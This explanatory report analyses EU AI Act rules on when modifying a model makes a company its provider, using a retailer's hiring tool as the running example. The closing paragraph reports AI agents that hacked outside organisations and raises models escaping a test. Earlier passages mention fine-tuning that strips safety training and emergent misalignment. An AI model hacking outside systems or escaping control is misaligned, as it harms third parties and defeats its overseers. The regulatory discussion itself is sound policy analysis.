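Schnurr finds the case less clear when recruiters rank applicants themselves but ask a chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees side by side. The Act lets a provider treat some systems in sensitive areas as not high-risk, including those that only prepare for an assessment, if they pose no significant risk of harm. Summarising CVs might qualify, but a summary that leaves out an applicant's best experience can decide the outcome just as a low score can.

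Schnurr's caution seems justified for summaries, and Hacker and Holweg's strictness for rankings. If pasting a CV into a chatbot always made the employer a provider, a great many ordinary businesses would have to complete a conformity assessment for a product whose workings they can't inspect. The chatbot's supplier wouldn't have to help them if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The practical answer for the retailer is to forbid recruiters from using the general chatbot to rank or score people, and to check that they comply.

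### When a modified model becomes the modifier's own

The Act's introductory text mentions that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose AI models into new ones, but no article specifies when a company that does so becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, it becomes the provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign is that the change used more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

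Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter per training token. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the one-third threshold at 2.1 × 10^24. Suppose the retailer has 100,000 old applications of about 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. Fine-tuning the model on them once takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the threshold.

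If the modifier trains the whole model, the number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out. The rule then depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as much training data as the original developer. To reach that threshold, the retailer would need 5 trillion tokens, or five billion job applications. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same new data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would treat models of different sizes unequally.

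| Original training compute | Compute for the modification | Share of the original | Above one-third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^19 (100 million tokens) | 0.0007% | No |
| 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^22 (100 billion tokens) | 0.7% | No |
| 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 | 40% | Yes |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | No |

A company that adds 4 × 10^23 FLOP to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP slightly exceeds the one-third threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent, so a company that reports 4 × 10^23 may have used only 2.8 × 10^23, which is below the threshold. In such close cases, the calculation is no substitute for examining how the modification changed the model.

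### When the original compute is unknown

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces it with the legal threshold for that type of model. The modifier then compares its own compute with one-third of the threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk (one-third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model (one-third of 10^23).

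The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. Suppose a company downloads the 70-billion-parameter model and trains it on 100 billion tokens of medical text. This uses 0.7 per cent of the original compute, far too little to make the company a provider under the main rule. But if the developer has never disclosed how much data it used, and the company can't work it out, the fallback applies, and the same training run exceeds its threshold of 3.3 × 10^22. The company would then become a provider, so it has good reason to ask the developer how much data it used before starting the training.

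### What the new model provider owes

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the duties cover only the modification. The company has to document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it normally also has to appoint a representative there. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), a group of compliance professionals, call these duties manageable and point out that companies usually need most of the records for other reasons.

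A modifier who becomes the provider of the new version takes on far heavier duties if the original model is classed as having systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the new version has systemic risk too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full set of systemic-risk duties. Few companies apart from the large developers have the staff to do this.

By contrast, when the original developer continues training a model after the first large run, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, even if the further training uses far more than one-third of the original compute. The developer must still update its documents and risk assessments. When a customer fine-tunes through a developer's API, it may be unclear which of them is modifying the model. The Commission decides case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. A vendor that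 only uploads examples to the developer's service can therefore argue that it is not the modifier.

A company that fine-tunes a model purely for its own use may be exempt from a model provider's duties. Schnurr notes that the exemption applies only if the internal process isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights, and the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Hiring affects applicants' rights, so the retailer couldn't rely on the exemption for a model that ranks applicants.

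A company can become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded its model from the EU market and a vendor builds it into a product for sale there, the Commission treats the vendor as the model's provider.

The Act gives developers of models released before August 2025 extra time to comply. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, written before the final guidelines, warned that a company that modified such a model could therefore have to comply before the original developer did. Endal and colleagues still listed the problem as unresolved in November 2025.

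### Four changes to the hiring tool

The two routes give different answers for the changes that the retailer is most likely to make.

| What the retailer does | Provider of a high-risk system? | Provider of a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a new prompt for the vendor's tool | Only if the vendor's assessment did not foresee the change and it affects compliance or the assessed purpose | No, because the weights stay the same |
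| Fine-tunes the tool's model on its past hiring decisions | Probably, unless the vendor's assessment covered it | Almost certainly not, because the compute is far too small |
| Puts its own name on the vendor's tool | Yes, though a contract can allocate the duties differently | No, in the Commission's approach |
| Uses a general chatbot to rank applicants | Yes | No |

In all four cases, any new duties come from the rules on systems. This makes sense for hiring, because a model fine-tuned on prejudiced decisions is mainly a danger to the retailer's applicants. The rules for high-risk systems require the provider to examine the system's data and accuracy, while an ordinary model provider mostly has to keep documents.

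Hacker and Holweg argue that the branding rule should extend to general-purpose models, so that a firm called Prompt Company that offered its staff "PromptCompany-GPT" would become a model provider. They acknowledge that the firm could avoid this by choosing a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". A duty that a firm can avoid by changing a label would not protect anyone, and Article 25 restricts the branding rule to high-risk systems.

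Companies don't seem to follow their reading. Endal and colleagues describe an IT firm that sells a chatbot platform built on GPT-4 under a new name, with its own prompts and a connection to customers' documents. The firm concluded that it was the provider of a system but not of a model, and that the system wasn't high-risk because the firm had prohibited high-risk uses and blocked them by technical means. It still decided to keep technical documentation.

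### Small changes with large effects

Compute measures how much somebody trained a model, but not what they trained it to do. The few minutes of fine-tuning that removed the safety training from Llama 3 would use far less than one-third of its original compute. Hacker and Holweg also point to "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) adds that later modifications can increase the risks of any type of foundation model, however the developer released it. Companies that hold the weights can usually make bigger changes than companies that fine-tune through an API, but they may also be better able to find and reduce the resulting risks.

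Hacker and Holweg illustrate the danger with a company that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. The original developer didn't do the fine-tuning, and the company that did used too little compute to meet the one-third test. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply either, since insulting people doesn't by itself make a chatbot high-risk. It is possible that no company would have to assess the new version's risks.

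The Commission set a high bar mainly to keep the rules proportionate. A spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models and "should not be unduly burdened" when the change is small. The guidelines describe the test as mainly forward-looking, since more modifications may meet it as companies use more compute to make them.

The Commission gives the systemic-risk duties to those who modify a model extensively because, it says, the original developer can't reasonably foresee what such changes will do. This implies that the developer should foresee smaller changes. It is easy to predict that somebody will strip the safety training from an openly released model, so the developer should consider that before release. This reasoning works for models with systemic risk but not for ordinary general-purpose models, whose providers have no duty to assess risks.

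Lowering the threshold at which modifiers take on a developer's duties would add little work for those who modify ordinary models, because they would only have to document their changes, but documentation would also prevent little harm. Lowering it for models with systemic risk could prevent more harm, but would impose full safety evaluations on companies that may have made a harmless change. The case for reform is therefore strongest for small modifications that weaken the safeguards of the most capable models.

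According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's consultation draft would also have made a modifier the provider if its training pushed a model's total compute over 10^25 FLOP for the first time. They welcomed this because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the upper tier by splitting the training between them. The final guidelines have no such rule, which leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company has used only 22 per cent of the original compute. The same can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still find that the model had changed significantly, even though the modification would not meet its numerical test.

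### Tests based on risk or behaviour

Hacker and Holweg rank the common ways of customising a model from light to heavy: prompts, settings such as temperature, retrieval from a company's documents, custom chatbots that combine prompts with retrieval, fine-tuning, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. They would normally treat everything lighter than fine-tuning as an insubstantial change. For fine-tuning, they reject both presuming that every change is substantial, which would require rigorous testing each time, and relying on compute alone to decide.

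Their own test keeps the one-third compute threshold and adds "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. The review is based partly on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A company would become the model's provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the review revealed major new risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data usually wouldn't make a company the provider, but fine-tuning on hate speech or heavily biased data would. A company that built a custom chatbot to evaluate CVs would probably not become a model provider, but it would become the provider of a high-risk system.

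Hacker and Holweg's proposal differs from the Commission's approach less than it seems to. The Commission already asks whether a modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it treats the one-third threshold as only an indication. It could treat the company with the hate-speech chatbot as a provider today. Hacker and Holweg would also require the modifier to check whether its changes create a major risk. This is a weakness, because a company that removes safeguards on purpose is unlikely to report such a risk. "Major" is also vague enough that honest companies could reach different answers.

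*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research service, proposes two direct measures for comparing how the original and modified models behave.

One gives each version a capability score in each of four cognitive areas and adds up the differences. If the original scored 5, 4, 4 and 3 and the modified version scored 5, 4, 3 and 5, the distance would be 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. (The scores are invented for illustration.) The other measure gives both versions the same multiple-choice questions and compares the probabilities they assign to each answer, with a correction for chance:

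similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the observed agreement is 0.85 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.60, the similarity is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. A score of 1 means the versions always choose the same answers with certainty, and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models would.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability scores because a general-purpose model is defined by its broad abilities. But these scores would largely miss the change that worries critics most, the removal of safety training, which may leave a model exactly as capable as before but more likely to help a criminal. The researchers recognise that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave a measure of propensities to future work. They also decline to set a threshold,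 which they regard as a policy choice.

Testing costs more than counting operations, so they suggest proxies such as the type of fine-tuning, the compute and the amount of data. They want experiments on how well each proxy predicts changes in behaviour. Some modifications would need a proxy other than training compute. For instance, reducing the numerical precision of the weights changes the model but may involve no training.

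Behavioural tests also can't simply borrow the rule for high-risk systems, because a general-purpose model, as Pacchiardi and colleagues observe, has no intended purpose that a modification could change. Schnurr's recommendations deal mainly with systems, which do have an intended purpose. Schnurr asks the AI Office for criteria based on new functions and changed performance, and for lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, similar to existing lists for software in medical devices. Such lists would help the retailer's HR department more than any formula, as long as the AI Office keeps them up to date.

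### The missing guidelines

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The Commission lists both as planned documents in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and MLex reported in December 2025 that work on several sets of guidelines would take place in 2026 (*Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*). In June 2026, Schnurr still described the guidelines on these two subjects as forthcoming. The Commission adopted separate guidelines on transparency in July, but it does not appear to have published either of the other two by early December.

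Endal and colleagues describe two ways for companies to deal with modified models in the meantime. A cautious company documents every adaptation as if it might trigger a provider's duties. A more pragmatic one assumes that the duties apply only if it has clearly changed the model's behaviour, generality or risks, or has crossed the compute threshold, but it may have to defend that judgement later. The cautious option takes little effort for the retailer. A dated record of each new prompt, setting and fine-tune would let it compare the tool with the vendor's original assessment.

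## What information and promises pass between developer and user

The retailer must know what the vendor tested before it can compare its own changes with the vendor's original assessment. The vendor, in turn, needs information about the model from the developer that trained it. The AI Act requires developers and vendors to pass on some of this information, and contracts cover much of the rest.

### What the vendor learns about the model

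The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum that a developer must tell companies building on its model. It mostly covers what an engineer needs to connect the model to other software, including the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the format and maximum size of its inputs, its licence and the developer's acceptable use policy. The developer must also describe the architecture, the number of parameters and, where applicable, the type, origin and processing of the training data. The list does not include test results, error rates or known weaknesses.

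The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the Code of Practice, has tick-boxes for who may see each item.

| Item | AI Office, on request | Vendor, without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To at least two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion |
| Sources of training data | Categories such as web crawling or user data | The same categories |
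| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes |
| How it obtained and selected the data | Yes | No |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | Yes | No |
| Any measures against bias in the data | Yes | No |
| Training compute | Yes | No |
| Software needed to use the model | No | Yes |

For a hiring tool, withholding the bias information is the hardest to defend, because the vendor has to look for bias in its own system. The form reserves the developer's description of its bias measures, with a recommended length of 200 words, for the authorities. Vendors also don't get the training compute figure. A vendor that fine-tunes the model needs it for the Commission's one-third test, and without it may face the much stricter fallback.

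Under *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), signatories promise to give vendors, on request, any further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Signatories must respond within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, and may still protect trade secrets. They also promise to update the documentation for new versions of a model and to keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release.

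Teichmann notes that a vendor's risk assessment depends heavily on the quality of these documents. If the developer describes its data processing in two vague sentences, the vendor can't fill in the missing detail.

### What reaches the retailer

From December 2027, the vendor must supply instructions for use with the hiring tool. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what they must contain, which is more useful to a buyer than the contents of Annex XII. The vendor must state how accurate the tool was in testing, what could reduce that accuracy and which foreseeable uses could endanger people's rights. It must explain how people should oversee the tool and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. The instructions must also cover maintenance, including software updates, and any changes to the tool that the vendor had planned by its initial conformity assessment.

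The vendor has to publish performance figures that the developer doesn't have to provide. This is mostly sensible, because the quality of a shortlist depends on the vendor's prompts and scoring method, which the developer has never seen. But testing the finished tool reveals errors more easily than their causes. If the tool ranks applications written in Polish badly, the vendor can report the problem but may not know whether the model's training data contained much Polish.

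The vendor has to give results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". A vendor of a hiring tool would struggle to argue that such results are inappropriate, but the article doesn't specify which groups to test. A retailer concerned about applicants with career gaps should ask for results for that group before it buys. It will also need the instructions for its data protection impact assessment, because Article 26 requires deployers to use them in it.

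The retailer has no matching right to the developer's documentation, which the Act reserves for companies that build the model into their own systems.

### What travels back to the developer

The retailer must tell the vendor about a serious incident "immediately", which draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) interprets as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Under the same draft, nobody may alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the incident's causes until the authorities know about the incident. The vendor can keep its own prompts unchanged, but it may have no way to prevent changes to a model that runs on the developer's servers.

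The retailer must report to the vendor, any importer or distributor, and the authorities, but has no duty to tell the model's developer. The vendor will probably contact the developer if it needs a fix, though it may prefer to adjust a prompt without telling the developer.

A developer that sells access through an API can look for misuse in the traffic, such as an account that repeatedly asks for malware. It can't see from this traffic whether a recruiter who used the model to rank applications read the ones at the bottom of the list. If a deployer runs the model from downloaded weights, the developer sees no traffic. Even IBM and Writer, which concentrate on business customers, have disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how much and for what purposes people use their models. More monitoring would help developers, but it would also expose personal data, since the traffic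 from a hiring tool consists largely of applicants' CVs.

The Digital Omnibus strengthened the help owed to a company that takes over as the provider of a high-risk system, for instance by modifying it substantially. The original provider must now tell that company about known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, give it technical access for testing. Annex XII includes neither requirement, so a company that takes over a finished tool has a clearer right to be told about the tool's faults than the tool's vendor has to be told about faults in the underlying model.

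### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) partly fills that gap. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies, so the developer of the model behind the hiring tool now clearly has to sign such an agreement.

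The paragraph exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools and components but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The vendor therefore needs no agreement with the programmers of an open-source program it uses to extract text from PDF files, but it does need one with the supplier of an open model it downloads.

The developer of an open model without systemic risk may owe the vendor no documentation under Article 53, yet has to agree in writing on the information the vendor needs. Thousands of companies may have downloaded the model without contacting the developer. An open-source licence is a poor substitute for a written agreement because it sets out what users may do with the software and usually disclaims any warranty. This requirement would work better for open models if developers published one standard agreement for everyone who uses their models in high-risk systems.

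A small vendor that pays for a frontier developer's model can't dictate the contract's terms, and Article 25(4) requires the contract to include only what is needed for compliance. The AI Office may publish voluntary template clauses for contracts with suppliers, which the vendor could at least cite when negotiating.

### What the standard contracts promise

Most vendors accept a developer's published terms. The main documents here are OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Service Specific Terms*. An indemnity (second row below) is a promise to cover another party's losses when an outsider makes a claim.

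| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on use | No breach of the law, OpenAI's policies or other people's rights; with some exceptions, no use of outputs to develop competing models | Use must comply with the Usage Policy and further restrictions in the terms |
| Indemnity | OpenAI covers claims that an API customer's use of outputs infringes intellectual property | The customer covers claims about its inputs or about use that breaks the policy |
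| Limits on liability | Neither side owes the other indirect or consequential damages | For beta services, the lower of $1,000 and the past 12 months' fees |
| Changes to terms | The service terms override the customer's main agreement if the two conflict | Customers get an email when Anthropic updates its terms or Usage Policy |

The restrictions in the first row come from a 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' contracts, quotes the exclusion of indirect damages as it stood in August 2026 in *OpenAI Business Terms*, and also quotes Anthropic's customer indemnity from May. One of the two indemnities in the table protects the customer and the other protects the developer, but Anthropic also announced in December 2023 that it would defend commercial customers against copyright claims.

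OpenAI's promise does not apply if the customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing. According to ConductAtlas, it also excludes some cases in which the customer modified the output, switched off safety features or had no right to use the input. A vendor that rewrites the model's summaries before recruiters see them should check the exact wording.

For a hiring tool, what the indemnity covers matters more than what it excludes. OpenAI's promise covers intellectual property claims, so it wouldn't help the vendor if a rejected applicant sued for discrimination. This division makes some sense, since the developer chose the training data and the vendor chose to use the model for hiring. But it works badly if the unfairness comes from the model itself, because the vendor then pays for a fault it couldn't detect or fix.

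Anthropic's liability for beta services never exceeds $1,000, however much the customer spends, so the vendor should keep experimental features out of a tool that affects people's jobs.

Audit rights are usually weaker than the phrase suggests. Anthropic offers customers reports such as SOC 2 Type II, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls over a period of months. These reports are useful evidence about whether applicants' data is safe, but not about whether the model treats applicants fairly. A small customer has little chance of negotiating its own inspection.

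The retailer also needs notice of a new model, not just an email about new contract terms. It should have the vendor promise to name the model version, announce changes in advance, provide logs and help answer applicants' questions. The contract should also let the retailer cancel without penalty if the tool fails a later test. The vendor can't count on similar terms from OpenAI, whose fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise.

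### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources, using an AI agent to help them search. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

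The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Among the best-known developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that the average score fell 17 points in a year. That comparison is shaky because only nine indicators stayed the same and several others became stricter. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

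Many of the indicators, such as the water used in training, make no difference to a shortlist. These matter more to the vendor and the retailer:

| Information | Developers that disclosed it, out of 13 | Why it matters for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 | It can explain a sudden shift in scores |
| Rules for naming and retiring versions | 7 at most | The vendor can plan its tests before a version disappears |
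| Risk tests before release, with results published at release | 4 | The vendor knows which dangers the developer has examined |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 | The vendor can judge what it needs to add |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 | A model may score well because it has already seen the answers |

The retailer can avoid the last problem by testing with its own old applications, which were probably never public, but it has no similar workaround for a missing retirement policy.

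The index measures only what developers tell the public, so a vendor may learn more under a contract. It also covers models that were current in May 2025, well before the AI Office could enforce the Act's rules. Still, the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of a model's risks. If so, vendors have some influence when they ask developers for information. But Amazon, which also sells its models mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

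### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have commercial, legal and security reasons for disclosing little about their models. A competitor could learn from the mix of data used to train a successful model. Copyright owners could use a list of training sources in court, and a frank account of a model's risks could help an injured customer sue. Details of security measures might help somebody steal the weights or bypass a filter.

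Security is a sound reason to withhold some details, but developers can apply it too broadly. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google both publish enough about their protection against theft to earn the point for it, yet cite security when they withhold other information. Eight of the 13 developers earned that point.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence about frontier developers. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading system costs, so a frontier developer has more to lose if a rival copies its methods.

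The vendor's best reply is that it only needs to know where the model fails, how results differ between groups and when the model will change. A developer can usually disclose these things without revealing how it trained the model, and a confidentiality agreement can protect anything sensitive. The Act already requires vendors and officials who receive a developer's documentation to keep trade secrets confidential. Article 25 also protects trade secrets when an old provider helps a new one, but that clause doesn't mention supplier agreements, so developers will want to write their own limits into those agreements.

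### An update changes the shortlist

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply. Before launch, the retailer runs 1,000 old applications through the hiring tool. The tool shortlists 160 of the 800 people with unbroken work histories and 40 of the 200 with career gaps, or 20 per cent of each group. The developer then updates the model. When the retailer next rescores the same applications, the tool shortlists 168 people (21 per cent) from the first group and 28 (14 per cent) from the second.

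The rejection rate for people with career gaps has risen from 80 to 86 per cent, while everyone else's has fallen from 80 to 79. The ratio between the two shortlisting rates is now 14 ÷ 21, or about 0.67, well below the four-fifths mark. The overall rejection rate has barely moved, from 80 to 80.4 per cent, so a vendor that monitors only that rate would probably miss the change.

The developer knows that it updated the model but has never seen these applications. The vendor may know about the update, particularly if it chose the new version itself. Developers often let API customers stay on a fixed, dated version, and the model then stays the same until the vendor switches or the developer retires that version. Only the retailer has the scores from before and after the update.

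If the developer has signed the Code, it has to update its documentation and give the vendor the current version. But the vendor could read every item meant for it on the form and still not learn that people with career gaps now do worse. Once the vendor finds out, it has to correct any figures in its instructions that are no longer true.

If the new results suggest a risk to applicants' rights, Article 26 requires the retailer to suspend the tool and report the problem. If the problem counts as a serious incident, the 24-hour deadline in the draft guidance would apply. The vendor can then ask the developer what changed, but may wait two weeks for an answer while recruiters read every application themselves.

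The vendor has the main duty to test again because, as system provider, it is responsible for the tool's accuracy. It may also need a new conformity assessment if the first one didn't allow for a different model. The developer may have thoroughly tested whether its updated model helps users with weapons and cyberattacks without checking how it ranks applicants for shop assistant jobs. The Act doesn't expressly require the retailer to repeat its trial, but the vendor can't run that trial without the retailer's job applications.

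A contract can prevent most of this by requiring the vendor to stay on a fixed, dated version of the model, run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 applications, and switch only after the retailer approves the results. At about 1,000 tokens per application, each run takes roughly a million input tokens, which usually costs a few dollars. But an old version may lack later security fixes, and the developer will eventually retire it. A promise of 90 days' notice would therefore help the retailer more than a promise never to change the model.

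### Complaining to the AI Office

If the developer withholds information the vendor is entitled to under the Act, the vendor can complain to the AI Office, which can fine model providers. The *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026) opened on 31 July. It covers alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, including missing documentation, copyright failings and, for the most advanced models, inadequate risk assessment or security.

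The vendor fills in a form in any official EU language, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider and gives enough detail for the Commission to assess the complaint. Supporting documents help, so a vendor complaining about the updated model has reason to keep its unanswered questions and the test results from both versions. Worse scores alone wouldn't prove a breach, because Articles 53 to 55 don't require the developer to keep a model's behaviour constant. The vendor also can't use this complaint process for a dispute over the written agreement under Article 25(4).

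The European Commission handles complaints confidentially but doesn't accept anonymous ones. That may discourage a vendor from complaining if its whole product depends on one developer's API. An employee may be able to use the separate whistleblower tool, which allows anonymity.

The retailer can't use the vendors' channel, because it only deploys the tool. The public form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so if the retailer suspects that the developer gave the vendor poor documentation, it has to persuade the vendor to complain.

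## Who supervises which layer

If the hiring tool treats applicants unfairly, which authority can act depends on which company caused the problem. In the EU, the AI Office supervises the developer of the model, while national authorities supervise most vendors and nearly all deployers. The AI Office can already fine developers, but national authorities can't enforce the high-risk rules against the vendor or the retailer until December 2027.

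### The Commission and the national authorities

The AI Office is legally part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The Commission also handles the EU's trade relations, and most of the largest developers are American. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. A Commission that wants to avoid a trade dispute has a reason to be lenient with a developer, even if its technical staff recommend otherwise.

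Each member state must appoint at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that certify products, and a market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale or in use. The notifying authority matters little for the hiring tool because, among the Act's listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems may need an outside certifier. The tool's vendor carries out its own conformity assessment, so the market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to examine the tool, possibly only after a complaint.

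If an EU institution used the tool to recruit its own staff, the European Data Protection Supervisor would replace the national authority.

### When the model's developer also sells the tool

The Digital Omnibus changed who supervises an AI system when one company provides both the system and the model it is built on. Under the amended Article 75, published in the European Union's Official Journal, the AI Office alone supervises such a system. The same applies if the model and system providers belong to one corporate group, so a developer can't split the supervision by putting its model and its products in separate subsidiaries.

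| Arrangement | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the tool | Who supervises its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor builds the tool on another company's model and sells it to the retailer | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| The model's developer sells its own hiring tool to the retailer | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| The developer uses its own tool to hire its own staff | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |
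| The retailer builds a tool for itself on another company's model | AI Office | National authority | National authority |

The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, regardless of who developed the model. LinkedIn is one of these platforms, so a LinkedIn feature that ranks candidates could come under the AI Office.

As an exception, national authorities keep control where a specialised regulator already exists. This covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, as well as certain systems provided by the police, border authorities and financial institutions.

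The legislators wanted more coherent supervision, and the second row of the table shows the advantage. If a developer's own hiring tool ranks women lower, the AI Office can examine the model, the instructions and the filters. But the national authority still supervises the retailer's recruiters, and it can't investigate the developer itself. It has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, by which time the retailer may have filled the jobs.

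Equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, can obtain documents that companies keep under the Act. The amended Article 77 requires them to ask the market surveillance authority, which requests the documents from the vendor or retailer if necessary. Equality bodies keep any separate powers they have under discrimination law.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can demand documents from a model's developer, require access to the model for its own tests, order measures to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

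The rule for systems is more lenient for small companies, which face the lower of the two figures. A vendor with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €150,000 for breaking most of the high-risk rules. The Omnibus also allowed fines for companies that fail to conclude the written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. Because that duty belongs to the high-risk rules, not the model chapter, a national authority could apparently enforce it against a frontier developer.

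*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page from the Commission's help desk, describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers for the Office to use when discussions aren't enough. This is a sensible approach while even the developers are still working out the tests. It also makes early enforcement hard to judge from outside, since a developer may fix a serious fault without the public ever hearing of it.

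For systems under its supervision, the AI Office has additional powers resembling those of a competition authority. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also accept a company's promises and make them binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, they can impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and binding promises, including the company's name and any fine. The help desk's list of powers over models does not include a right to search premises, so a company that provides both a model and a system is more exposed to inspection than one that provides only a model.

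### The first requests for information

Within weeks of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested, and saw an end to the very cooperative approach of the first year.

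The European Commission sent requests to some of the most advanced AI developers, which had to describe how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She didn't name the developers, but said that others got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

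The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores both risks a fine.

The copyright requests are easier to enforce than the security ones, because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary. A developer can describe its safeguards fully and honestly and still leave the AI Office unsure whether they would stop a determined thief. The Office would then need its own tests or outside experts to find out.

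By mid-October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One incident, the attack on Hugging Face in July, happened days before the Commission gained its powers. The investigation raises the harder question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

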